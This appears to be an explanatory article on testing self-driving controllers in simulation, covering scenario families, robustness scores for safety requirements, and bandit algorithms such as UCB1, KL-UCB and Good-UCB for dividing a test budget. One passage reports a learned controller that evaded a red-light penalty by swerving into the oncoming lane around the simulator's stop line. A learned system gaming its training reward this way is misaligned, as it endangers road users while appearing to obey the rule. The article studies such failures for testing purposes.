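# Bandit search over driving scenarios: finding failures of learned controllers with upper-confidence-bound selection

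## Learned driving controllers, scenario families and safety requirements

Bandit search over driving scenarios is a method for testing self-driving software in a simulator. The tester sorts the traffic situations that the software might encounter into groups, runs a test from one group, scores how badly the software did, and uses the scores so far to pick the next group. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model of a gambler who divides a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. One rule for picking the next group, upper-confidence-bound selection, favours groups in which the software has done badly and groups that the tester has hardly tried.

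Testers use simulators because road testing takes too long. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that an automated system would need more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human. Testers also can't have a pedestrian step in front of a real car a thousand times. But a realistic simulation takes tens of seconds or more, so testers can run only a small number of tests and need to choose them well.

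### Learned and rule-based controllers

The controller under test is the driving software whose failures the tester is trying to find. It receives sensor readings or a list of nearby objects many times a second and returns steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers write rule-based controllers by hand. A standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Anyone with the formula can work out what the car will do as the gap shrinks. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe this model and MOBIL, a lane-changing rule, as typical of the simple models behind simulated traffic.

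A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) the training procedure adjusts. In imitation learning the network copies recorded driving. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, starts from $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took in it, and looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

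$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the network's own action, and $\ell$ measures its difference from the expert's, typically as a squared difference for continuous actions such as steering angle. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead drives in a simulator, where it earns points for reaching its destination and penalties for crashing. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the total. This training reward differs from the reward in a bandit search, which goes to the search method and is higher when the controller does worse. Either kind of training can produce an end-to-end controller, which maps camera images directly to the car's motion.

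Controllers trained by imitation are known to compound small errors. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, notes that each recorded scene shows only one of several sensible things a driver could have done, and that the recordings rarely include recoveries from mistakes. So when the network drifts a little, it reaches situations that its training data do not cover and errs again. In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective, which compares outputs with fixed recordings, and actual driving, where the controller's own actions determine what happens next.

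Xiaomi trained a teacher network by reinforcement learning, starting from random parameters, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. The teacher has 5.7 million parameters and receives the exact positions of the surrounding traffic. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learned to reproduce the teacher's trajectories. This second network scored 95.3 on the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, against 94.8 for the human driver. These are the company's own figures, and an average score gives little indication of where the remaining failures are.

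*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an odd failure in a learned controller. The team trained controllers by self-play, with copies of the same controller driving among one another on a map of Tartu. The training simulator represented a traffic light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised the controller for crossing it on red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane. When tested in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the controller sometimes passed a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane and going round the end of the line, which would have avoided the penalty in training. The team inspected 110 red-light violations by hand and found that about 16% were of this kind. The rest arose because CARLA counts a violation differently from the training simulator when the light changes after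 the car has crossed the line.

Nobody wrote that detour into the program, and reading the program would not reveal it. A neural network's code is much the same whatever the network has learned. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands or millions of numbers, no single one of which corresponds to a driving rule. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) explains that the training methods generally don't guarantee that the controller will behave as intended in unusual cases. Some methods can prove properties of a controller from its equations by computing whether the car can ever reach an unsafe state. But the general problem is undecidable, and for neural networks these methods work only when the architecture is convenient or the inputs are few. They are far from able to handle a controller that takes camera images. The remaining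 option is black-box testing, in which the tester runs the whole system and looks at the outcome.

A single car can combine learned and rule-based control. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, into a learned end-to-end policy. Safety in the direction of travel, though, depends on the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead and then on a hand-written layer that sets the speed. If a tester made such a car hit the one in front, the fault could lie in either the model's estimate or the hand-written layer.

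### From a type of crash to a single test

A tester needs a list of situations to start from, and crash statistics supply one. For the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. They arrived at 37 types, counting "other". The most frequent were these:

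| Pre-crash type | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 |
| Control loss without prior vehicle action | 529,000 |
| Vehicle(s) turning at non-signalized junctions | 435,000 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 |
| Road edge departure without prior vehicle maneuver | 334,000 |

Those five make up 45% of the total. Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, later revised the set to 36 types in nine groups, which cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, based a library of simulator scripts on the 2007 list. All such lists count the crashes of human drivers, but a learned controller may well fail in situations that people handle without thinking.

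A pre-crash type is still only a phrase. To simulate "lead vehicle decelerating", the tester has to say how fast both cars go, how far apart they are and how hard the front one brakes. Zhong and colleagues describe three levels of detail: a description in words, a set of parameter ranges (a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second), and a set of exact values (15 metres per second). A scenario family, as the term is used here, belongs to the middle level, and a concrete scenario to the last. An invented but realistic version of the family might have these parameters:

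| Parameter | Range in the family | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed of the tested car | 10–30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Starting speed of the lead car | 10–30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Starting gap | 10–60 m | 25 m |
| Time at which the lead car brakes | 1–6 s | 3 s |
| Deceleration of the lead car | 1–8 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² |
| Road friction coefficient | 0.3–1.0 | 0.8 |

Testers often write scenario families in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes in which a parameter can be a range instead of a number. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example set at a four-way intersection, where the other car's speed ranges from 7 to 10 metres per second. The ego car (the car that the controller under test drives) follows a script in this example, and its target speed, its braking force (0.5 to 1.0) and the distance at which it starts to brake (10 to 20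 metres) are also ranges. So three of the four numerical parameters describe the scripted driver. When a tester replaces the script with a real controller, the controller's own decisions replace some or all of those three, and the family varies less than its parameter count suggests.

### Requirements and robustness

The tester also needs a precise statement of what counts as failure. Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements say that some measured quantity is at least zero at a given moment. Larger statements combine these with "not", "and" and "until", and from those come two further operators, "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. For seven of their scenarios, Viswanadha and colleagues required the ego car to stay at least 5 metres from other vehicles at all times. With $d(t)$ for the distance to the nearest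 vehicle and $T$ for the length of the run, that is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\big(d(t) - 5 \ge 0\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ (for "globally") means "always".

A run either meets this requirement or breaks it, but the logic also yields a number for the margin, the robustness, written $\rho$. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. The robustness of a basic statement is the measured quantity itself, here $d(t) - 5$. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value in the window, and "always" takes the smallest. The robustness of the distance requirement is therefore the margin at the worst moment. Take two short runs, with the distance recorded once a second:

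| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance (m) | 14.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Run A: distance − 5 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | **1.2** | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Run B: distance (m) | 14.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Run B: distance − 5 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | **−1.2** | −0.4 | 4.0 |

Run A has robustness +1.2, so it meets the requirement by 1.2 metres. Run B has robustness −1.2, so its scenario is a counterexample.

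Whether a run passes can depend on the requirement's time window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One throttle pattern takes the car to 119.6 within the window and past 120 shortly afterwards. The run's robustness is about +0.4, so it passes.

A robustness score is only as sensible as the requirement behind it. Viswanadha and colleagues measured their 5 metres between the centres of the vehicles, and they describe the resulting counterexamples as approximately collisions or near-collisions. The qualifier is needed because traffic lanes are often around 3.5 metres wide, so two cars passing safely side by side in neighbouring lanes can break the requirement. The worst-moment rule also ignores duration, so a car that comes within 3.8 metres of another for an instant gets a lower score than one that stays at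 4.5 metres for ten seconds. Chang and colleagues tried adding up all the clearance violations in a run instead of taking the largest, and in some cases this changed which of two trajectories ranked better.

### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a counterexample. Let $x$ be a list of parameter values, $X$ the set of all lists that the family's ranges allow, and $M(x)$ the record of what happens when the simulator runs $x$ with the controller in the ego car. The problem is then

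$$\min_{x \in X}\ \rho\big(\varphi, M(x)\big)$$

and the tester can stop as soon as some $x$ gives a negative value. The formula needs nothing from inside $M$, so the same search works on a neural network, a hand-written planner or a mixture. The price is that the tester has no equation for $\rho$ as a function of $x$ and learns its value at one point per simulation. The nested minima and maxima also make the function jagged, with many separate low points, so methods that follow a smooth slope downhill are a poor fit. Robustness still gives a search more to go on than pass or fail would, since a margin of 1.2 metres marks a more promising neighbourhood than a margin of 9. That helps only where near misses really do lie close to failures.

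Testing every combination of parameter values on a grid requires too many runs. The family in the table above has 6 parameters, so a grid with 10 values for each has $10^6$ points, each needing one run. At the 20 seconds or so per run that Chang and colleagues report in their experiments, this would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days, for one family and one version of the controller. Doubling the number of values per parameter multiplies the time by $2^6 = 64$, to about 40 years. Running simulations in parallel reduces the time only in proportion to the number of processes. Viswanadha and colleagues got roughly 3 to 5 times as many simulations out of 5 parallel processes. A grid also wastes runs on parameters that don't matter. If only the lead car's deceleration matters, a million runs test just ten different decelerations, each of them 100,000 times.

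Random sampling avoids this by drawing every parameter afresh for each run. Suppose that a share $p$ of the family, measured by volume within the ranges, consists of counterexamples. The chance that $n$ independent uniform draws hit at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

and the number of parameters does not appear in it. If $p$ is 1%, then 300 runs give a 95% chance of a hit and take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the same chance takes about 30,000 runs and a week. These are the figures that a cleverer search has to improve on. Where half the family fails, random sampling needs two runs on average, and there is hardly anything to improve.

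Random points can clump and leave gaps. Quasi-random sampling spreads them more evenly, and this field usually uses the Halton sequence. The first parameter's value comes from writing the run number in binary and mirroring its digits behind the point. Run 1 gives 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2; run 2 is "10" and gives 0.01, which is 1/4; run 3 gives 3/4, and the next four runs give 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8. Each new value lands in a gap between earlier ones. The second parameter uses base 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on), the third uses base 5, and later parameters use the next prime numbers. A final step scales these values from between 0 and 1 to each parameter's range. Neither uniform random sampling nor Halton sampling uses the results of earlier runs, so they are the natural baselines for adaptive methods. An adaptive method that finds no more counterexamples than they do, or no more varied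 ones, has gained nothing from its feedback.

Unlike adaptive methods, the baselines allow a simple estimate of how often the controller fails. If 300 uniform random runs produce no counterexample, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the scenario family fails. Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals of this kind only for their Halton runs, which they treated as an approximation of random sampling. An adaptive search chooses each test based on earlier results, so the share of failures among its tests depends on the search as well as the controller, and a run of passes doesn't permit such a simple calculation. Even the random-sampling figure is a share of the parameter ranges, and it would match the share in real traffic only if every combination of values occurred there equally often.

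A counterexample shows that the controller can break the requirement in this simulator. A search that finds none may have been too short or looked in the wrong place, and its result doesn't cover scenario families, requirements or simulator inaccuracies outside the test. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports a controller that drove for hours without a collision, on both training routes and new ones. At 20 decisions a second, each hour contains 72,000 decisions. But there were no other vehicles on the road, so the result is evidence about lane following and turning, and doesn't cover even a basic scenario such as "lead vehicle decelerating".

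## How upper-confidence-bound selection divides a test budget

Random and Halton sampling choose concrete scenarios within one scenario family. A tester usually has several families and a single budget, and must also decide how many runs to give each family. An equal split wastes runs when the controller fails often in one family and rarely in the others, but the tester doesn't know which family that is before running some tests.

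### The bandit problem

In bandit terms, each of $K$ families is an arm. At every step the tester picks a family $i$, runs a concrete scenario drawn at random from it, and records a reward between 0 and 1. In the simplest scheme the reward is 1 for a counterexample and 0 for a pass, so the mean reward $\mu_i$ is the family's failure rate. (Arms can be other things too: ranges of a single parameter, branches of a search tree or, with a surrogate model to predict outcomes, individual scenarios.)

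Let $\mu^*$ be the highest of the means, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ the gap between the best family and family $i$, and $n_i(T)$ the number of runs that family $i$ gets out of $T$. The expected regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[n_i(T)]$$

If the controller fails in 25% of braking scenarios, the highest rate of any family, and in no left turns, each left-turn run adds 0.25 to the regret.

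Always testing the family with the highest average so far is a poor rule. Suppose the controller fails in 30% of cut-ins, but it passes the first cut-in test and fails the first braking test. The average for cut-ins is then 0, and the average for braking stays above 0 however many passes follow, so the tester never runs another cut-in.

### UCB1 and its guarantee

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1 that avoids this trap. The tester runs each family once and from then on picks the family with the highest score

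$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the family's average reward so far, $n_i$ its number of runs and $t$ the number of runs in all families together. The square root is the bonus. It shrinks as a family gets more runs and grows slowly while the tester is busy elsewhere, so every family eventually gets another turn.

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n_i$ rewards between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean:

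$$P\big(\mu_i \ge \bar{x}_i + c\big) \le e^{-2 n_i c^2}$$

Auer and colleagues let the permitted chance of error fall as $t^{-4}$. Setting $e^{-2n_ic^2} = t^{-4}$ and taking logarithms gives $2n_ic^2 = 4\ln t$, so $c = \sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$. After 75 runs the permitted chance of error is about 1 in 32 million, which is why the bonus is so wide.

The fourth power makes the proof work. At step $t$, the best family and a weaker one could each have had almost any number of runs up to $t$. The proof covers all of these roughly $t^2$ pairs, and each pair brings two possible errors of probability $t^{-4}$. That makes at most $2/t^2$ for the step, and the sum of this over all steps is only $\pi^2/3$, however long the search goes on. When neither error occurs, UCB1 can prefer the weaker family only while twice that family's bonus exceeds the gap $\Delta_i$. This stops once the family has had $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$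 runs. Multiplying by the regret per run gives the theorem:

$$R_T \le 8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i$$

The main term grows with the logarithm of the budget, so it only doubles when the budget rises from a thousand runs to a million. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no method can make the regret grow more slowly than that.

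The theorem doesn't require the families to be independent of one another. It requires rewards between 0 and 1, and the expected reward of the next run in family $i$ must be $\mu_i$ regardless of earlier results. Fresh random draws from a family satisfy this last condition. Halton points strictly don't, because each point depends on the previous ones, and neither does an adaptive search that gets better at finding failures as it runs.

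The guarantee is very loose for realistic budgets. Suppose four families have true failure rates of 25%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the budget is 1,000 runs. The theorem limits the regret to about 1,697 failures, but spending every run on the worst family would lose only 250. Dividing the runs equally loses 0.1125 failures per run, and the bound per run doesn't drop below that until about 22,000 runs. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) argues more generally that both of the usual ways of judging regret can be far too pessimistic at finite budgets or on particular problems. It instead predicts UCB1's regret from the number of plays each arm will typically get, and that number is also more useful to a tester.

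### Four families after 75 runs

Here is an invented example. A tester has run 75 scenarios from four families, with a reward of 1 for each failure:

| Family | Runs | Failures | Average | Bonus | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Unprotected left turn | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.31 | **1.31** |
| Lead-vehicle braking | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

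UCB1 next tests the left turn, the only family in which the controller has never failed. Braking ranks last, despite having the most failures and the highest failure rate. If the controller keeps passing the left turn, UCB1 runs that family four times in a row before switching to the pedestrian family. This is defensible because five passes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A controller that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five runs about one time in six. But the left turn's score of 1.31 is odd as an estimate of a failure rate, which can't exceed 1.

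For a long time, the bonus is so large that differences of a few percentage points between families hardly affect the choice. At $t = 1{,}000$, a family would need $2\ln(1000)/0.05^2 \approx 5{,}526$ runs before its bonus fell to 0.05, more than five times as many as the tester has made in total. Even if all 1,000 runs had gone to one family, its bonus would still be 0.12.

Setting the families' scores equal gives a rough estimate of how UCB1 divides 1,000 runs among them, because testing a family tends to lower its score, which keeps the scores close together. The calculation below does this for two sets of true failure rates. It ignores luck by assuming that each observed average equals the true rate.

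| Family | Rate, failures common | Runs | Rate, failures rare | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 25% | 492 | 2% | 275 |
| Cut-in | 20% | 292 | 1% | 252 |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 137 | 0.5% | 241 |
| Left turn | 0% | 79 | 0% | 232 |
| *Expected failures* | | *195* | | *9.2* |
| *Same, with equal division* | | *137.5* | | *8.75* |

UCB1 finds about 40% more failures than equal division when failures are common, but only about half a failure more when they are rare, a difference too small to notice in an experiment. A tester who knew in advance that braking was the worst family could expect 20 failures from the same budget. Failures are normally rare for a controller good enough to be worth testing, so plain UCB1 with pass-or-fail rewards often divides the budget almost equally among the scenario families.

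### Narrower bonuses

The simplest remedy is a smaller constant. In *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, Garivier and Cappé (2011) ran simulations with a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n_i)}$, half of UCB1's. This cuts the number of runs needed for a bonus of 0.05 at $t = 1{,}000$ to a quarter, about 1,382. Their proof for this kind of bonus adds $3\ln\ln t$ to $\ln t$, which roughly doubles it at $t = 75$, but they omit this term in practice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports a logarithmic guarantee for every constant above the halved one, but not for the halved one itself, which performs best.

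Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that shrinks the bonus when a family's rewards vary little. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, though they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. Rewards vary little when failures are rare, but UCB1-Tuned also adds a bonus to its estimate of the variance. After 1,000 runs, a family needs more than 221 of those runs before its measured variance affects its score.

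KL-UCB gets at the cause of the problem. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most erratic rewards possible, those of a fair coin. For a coin, the share of heads in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For a controller that fails 1% of the time, the share of failures in 100 runs has a standard deviation of only 1 point. KL-UCB measures the distance between an observed share $p$ and a possible true rate $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

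$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which rises steeply as $q$ moves away from a $p$ near zero. The score is the largest rate that the results don't yet rule out:

$$\max\{\,q \in [0,1] : n_i\, d(\bar{x}_i, q) \le \ln t\,\}$$

This practical version again omits the extra $3\ln\ln t$. A computer finds $q$ in a few numerical steps, and the score can't exceed 1. For a family with no failures, the score simplifies to $1 - t^{-1/n_i}$. At $t = 1{,}000$, such a family needs 135 runs for its score to fall to 0.05, compared with 5,526 under UCB1. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) shows that KL-UCB always has the smaller guaranteed regret, and that replacing $d$ with the quadratic $2(p-q)^2$ gives ordinary UCB.

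In the example, KL-UCB scores the left turn at 0.58 and braking at 0.48. The left turn is still next, but if that run passes, the search moves to the pedestrian family. With the rare failure rates of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0%, the same balancing calculation for KL-UCB gives braking about 458 of the 1,000 runs and the left turn 123. The expected number of failures rises from 9.2 to about 12.5, although luck alone moves the count in a single search by three or four.

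Garivier and Cappé simulated a similar case with ten arms, one with a mean of 0.1 and three each with means of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. KL-UCB's regret came close to the theoretical minimum, and its lead over ordinary UCB was clearer than in their test with means of 0.9 and 0.8. They repeated each simulation 50,000 times because 1,000 repetitions had not been enough on the simpler test. Unlucky early results occasionally lead a bandit search to underestimate the best arm and then rarely select it for a very long time. Narrower bonuses make this more likely, and UCB1-Tuned looked especially risky in their plots. A tester normally runs a search only a handful of times and would probably never learn that one run had failed this way.

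Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. The tester keeps a probability distribution for each family's failure rate, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the family with the highest draw. A common starting point is to treat all failure rates as equally likely, in which case $f$ failures in $n$ runs give a beta distribution with parameters $f+1$ and $n-f+1$. A family with few runs has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw. For the example the methods compare as follows:

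| Family | Failures / runs | UCB1 | Half the bonus | KL-UCB | Chance of selection, Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0 / 5 | 1.31 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Pedestrian | 1 / 10 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Cut-in | 4 / 20 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Braking | 10 / 40 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 46% |

Every upper-confidence-bound rule in the table ranks the families in the same order, with the lowest failure rate first. Thompson sampling chooses braking most often. All of these methods would move towards braking as evidence accumulated, but some would take more runs than others.

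A tester can also base the reward on robustness instead of pass or fail. For a 5-metre distance requirement, the reward could be $(5-\rho)/10$, limited to between 0 and 1. A run with robustness +1.2 then gets 0.38 and a run with −1.2 gets 0.62, so near misses raise a family's average reward even where failures are too rare to observe. The bonus stays as wide as before, so this helps only if the families' average rewards differ more than their failure rates do.

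It also changes the target of the search. Suppose the controller always passes with exactly 1 metre to spare in one family, while in another it usually keeps well clear but comes within 2 metres of another vehicle in one run out of ten, a robustness of −3. The safe family has an average reward of 0.40 and the dangerous one 0.08, so UCB1 would eventually concentrate on the safe family, which contains no counterexamples.

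### Most failures, worst failure, worst family

Low regret means that the search has collected nearly as much reward as possible. With pass-or-fail rewards, this means it has produced nearly as many failing runs as possible. This suits a team that wants many failing runs, for instance as extra training data, but a tester may well want something else.

Someone worried about severity would like to find the single worst outcome within the budget. Suppose the controller scrapes other cars at 5 km/h in a quarter of cut-ins, and hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h in one crossing out of a hundred. An ordinary bandit rewarded for failures heads for the cut-ins. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, define the reward of a whole search as its largest observation. Their extreme regret is the expected shortfall from the largest value that the best single arm would have produced with the same number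 of runs:

$$\max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{k,t}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,t}\Big]$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is the value that arm $k$ would give at step $t$, and $I_t$ is the arm chosen. The best arm for this purpose is the one with the heaviest tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls most slowly as the values grow. This arm often has a low average. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates the shape of each arm's tail, uses it to compute an optimistic estimate of the largest value in $n$ draws, and picks the arm with the highest estimate.

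ExtremeHunter needs the chance of a value above $x$ to fall approximately as a power law, $Cx^{-\alpha}$. It also needs to know in advance a limit on how far the tails depart from that law. Network traffic, one of the paper's motivating cases, can have such tails. Most measures of driving severity can't, because distance never falls below zero and impact speed has a physical ceiling. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) proves that without some assumption of this kind, no strategy is guaranteed to do as well, even in the long run, as always using the single best arm. In *Max K-armed bandit* (2017), Achab, Clémençon and colleagues refined the analysis of ExtremeHunter and found that the extreme problem can, to some extent, be turned into an ordinary bandit problem. For driving tests, a cruder way to do this is to use a reward that stays at zero below some severity threshold.

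A third possible aim is to identify the most failure-prone family, perhaps to decide where to collect new training data. Failures found along the way then don't count, and the search is judged by its simple regret, the gap between the most failure-prone family and the one the tester names at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that a smaller guaranteed regret during the search forces a larger simple regret in the worst case. A low-regret search gives the less failure-prone families only a logarithmic number of runs, so evidence against them builds up slowly. As the budget grows, UCB1's simple regret falls no faster than a power of the number of runs, while that of equal division falls exponentially.

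This is again a statement about large budgets. The same paper finds that UCB-type rules can beat equal division at small and moderate ones, and the example with common failures agrees. To name the right family, the tester has to tell braking, at 25%, from cut-ins, at 20%. With 250 runs each, the chance of getting the two in the wrong order is about 9%. With UCB1's 492 and 292 runs it is about 5%, because fewer runs have gone to families that were never in contention. (Both figures treat the numbers of runs as fixed in advance and use a normal approximation.)

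Successive Rejects, a best-arm identification method covered in the 2012 survey, tests all remaining families equally and drops the one with the lowest average at the end of each phase. With four families and 1,000 runs, the first family dropped gets 158 runs, the next gets 210, and the last two get 315 each. The error is about 7%, which is better than equal division on this example and slightly worse than UCB1.

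### Counting failures and counting failure modes

Engineers often want a list of different things to fix. Suppose all ten braking failures in the example happen because the controller reacts late when the lead car brakes hard on a wet road. The team would understand this defect after the first or second failure. UCB1 still records a full reward each time the defect recurs, so the braking average stays at 0.25 and the search keeps choosing braking scenarios. Over 1,000 runs with the common failure rates, braking would get 492 runs and produce about 123 failures, all showing the same defect. This is good performance as measured by regret, but the team would have learned more from a family in which the controller failed three times for three different reasons.

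To reward new failure modes, a tester needs a rule for when two failures count as the same. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) used one in a contest between six programs that generate virtual roads to make a lane-keeping controller leave its lane. It describes each failure by four features: how many directions the road takes, its sharpest curvature, how much the steering angle varies and how close the car drives to the edge of the lane. The features cover only the 30 metres before and after the failure. Each feature's range is divided into ten intervals, which gives a map of 10,000 cells, and a program's score depends on how many cells its failures occupy.

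The contest tested two controllers. DAVE-2 is a neural network trained by behaviour cloning, and BeamNG.AI is a planner that comes with the simulator and has the geometry of the whole road in advance. The winning program, CRAG, caused 43.3 failures per search on the planner and 6.0 on DAVE-2. We can't rank the controllers by these numbers, because the planner drove at up to 70 km/h and DAVE-2 at up to 25 km/h, and the contest defined leaving the lane differently for each. For both controllers, the programs that found more failures generally covered more cells too, so counting failures alone would have given similar results. That may not hold for a bandit, which returns to a family because the controller has failed there before. Cells also only approximate causes, since one defect can produce failures in several neighbouring cells.

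Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, designed a bandit method for finding distinct items. Their original problem was to find the few dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible faults in a power grid, with only tens of minutes to run simulations. They had several ways of generating likely faults and had to choose which to draw from next. Each dangerous fault counted only once, however often it came up.

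Their method, Good-UCB, estimates the chance that the next draw from an arm will be a dangerous fault not yet seen. The estimate goes back to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German ciphers, and it is simply the number of relevant items seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If many items have turned up only once, there are probably more that haven't turned up at all. If everything has appeared several times, the arm is nearly exhausted. The score is

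$$\frac{u_i}{n_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}}$$

where $u_i$ counts the items that arm $i$ has produced exactly once and no other arm has produced. The first sighting of a failure mode raises an arm's estimate. The second sighting lowers it, because the mode no longer counts as seen once.

Good-UCB can be applied to the four families by treating failure modes as the items. Braking's ten failures share a single mode, so $u_i = 0$. Suppose the four cut-in failures belong to three modes, one seen twice and two seen once, which gives 2/20 = 0.10. The pedestrian family has one mode seen once, also 0.10. With $C = 1/2$, the value in one of the paper's simulations, the scores are about 0.53 for the left turn, 0.48 for the pedestrian family, 0.37 for cut-ins and 0.19 for braking. UCB1 also put braking last, but only because braking had the most runs, and it would return to braking as the other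 families caught up. Good-UCB's estimate for braking stays at zero until a new kind of braking failure appears.

The paper gives two kinds of guarantee, both on the assumption that no relevant item can come from more than one arm. One of them limits how many items Good-UCB misses compared with a strategy that knows the true chances. It is even looser than UCB1's, at about 4,100 missed items for four arms and 1,000 draws. The other compares long-run speeds when the set of items is very large and each arm draws uniformly from its own share. Let $q_i$ be the share of arm $i$'s items that are relevant, and let the search stop when every arm has at most a share $\lambda$ still undiscovered. In units of the number of items per arm, Good-UCB and equal division need about

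$$\sum_{i:\,q_i>\lambda}\ln\frac{q_i}{\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad K\ln\frac{\max_i q_i}{\lambda}$$

draws respectively. One of the paper's simulations has seven arms with relevant shares of 51.2%, 25.6% and so on, halving down to 0.8%. For $\lambda = 0.8\%$ the formulas give 14.6 and 29.1, so equal division takes twice as long. If all the arms had the same share, the two would be equal.

Driving tests violate the non-overlap assumption whenever one defect causes failures in two scenario families, as late braking could easily do in cut-ins and lead-vehicle braking. Good-UCB can still run when families overlap, and it clearly beat equal division in an experiment where the arms drew from overlapping sets of numbers and the relevant items were the primes. Defining the failure modes is a greater difficulty. Power-grid faults already have names, but every driving counterexample has slightly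 different parameter values, so the outcome depends on how coarsely the tester groups them. If the groups are very fine, every failure counts as new, and Good-UCB's estimate becomes the plain failure rate.

### When the controller changes during the search

Developers often retrain a learned controller on the failures found so far and then continue testing, which breaks UCB1's assumption that each family's mean failure rate is fixed. If retraining cuts the braking failure rate from 25% to 2%, the 492 earlier braking runs still count towards the recorded average, and it would take about 590 more braking runs to halve it. Retraining can also make the controller worse in a family it used to handle well, where the long record of passes keeps the average failure rate low. UCB1 would still test that family occasionally, but at a rate suited to the old controller.

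Auer and colleagues list mean rewards that change over time as an open extension of their work, so their theorem covers a search only up to the controller's first retraining. Resetting all counts for each new version makes the theorem apply again, but the search must then relearn everything, and with a few hundred runs per version it never gets far from dividing the runs equally among scenarios. Giving old results less weight is a compromise that requires a guess about how much the controller has changed.

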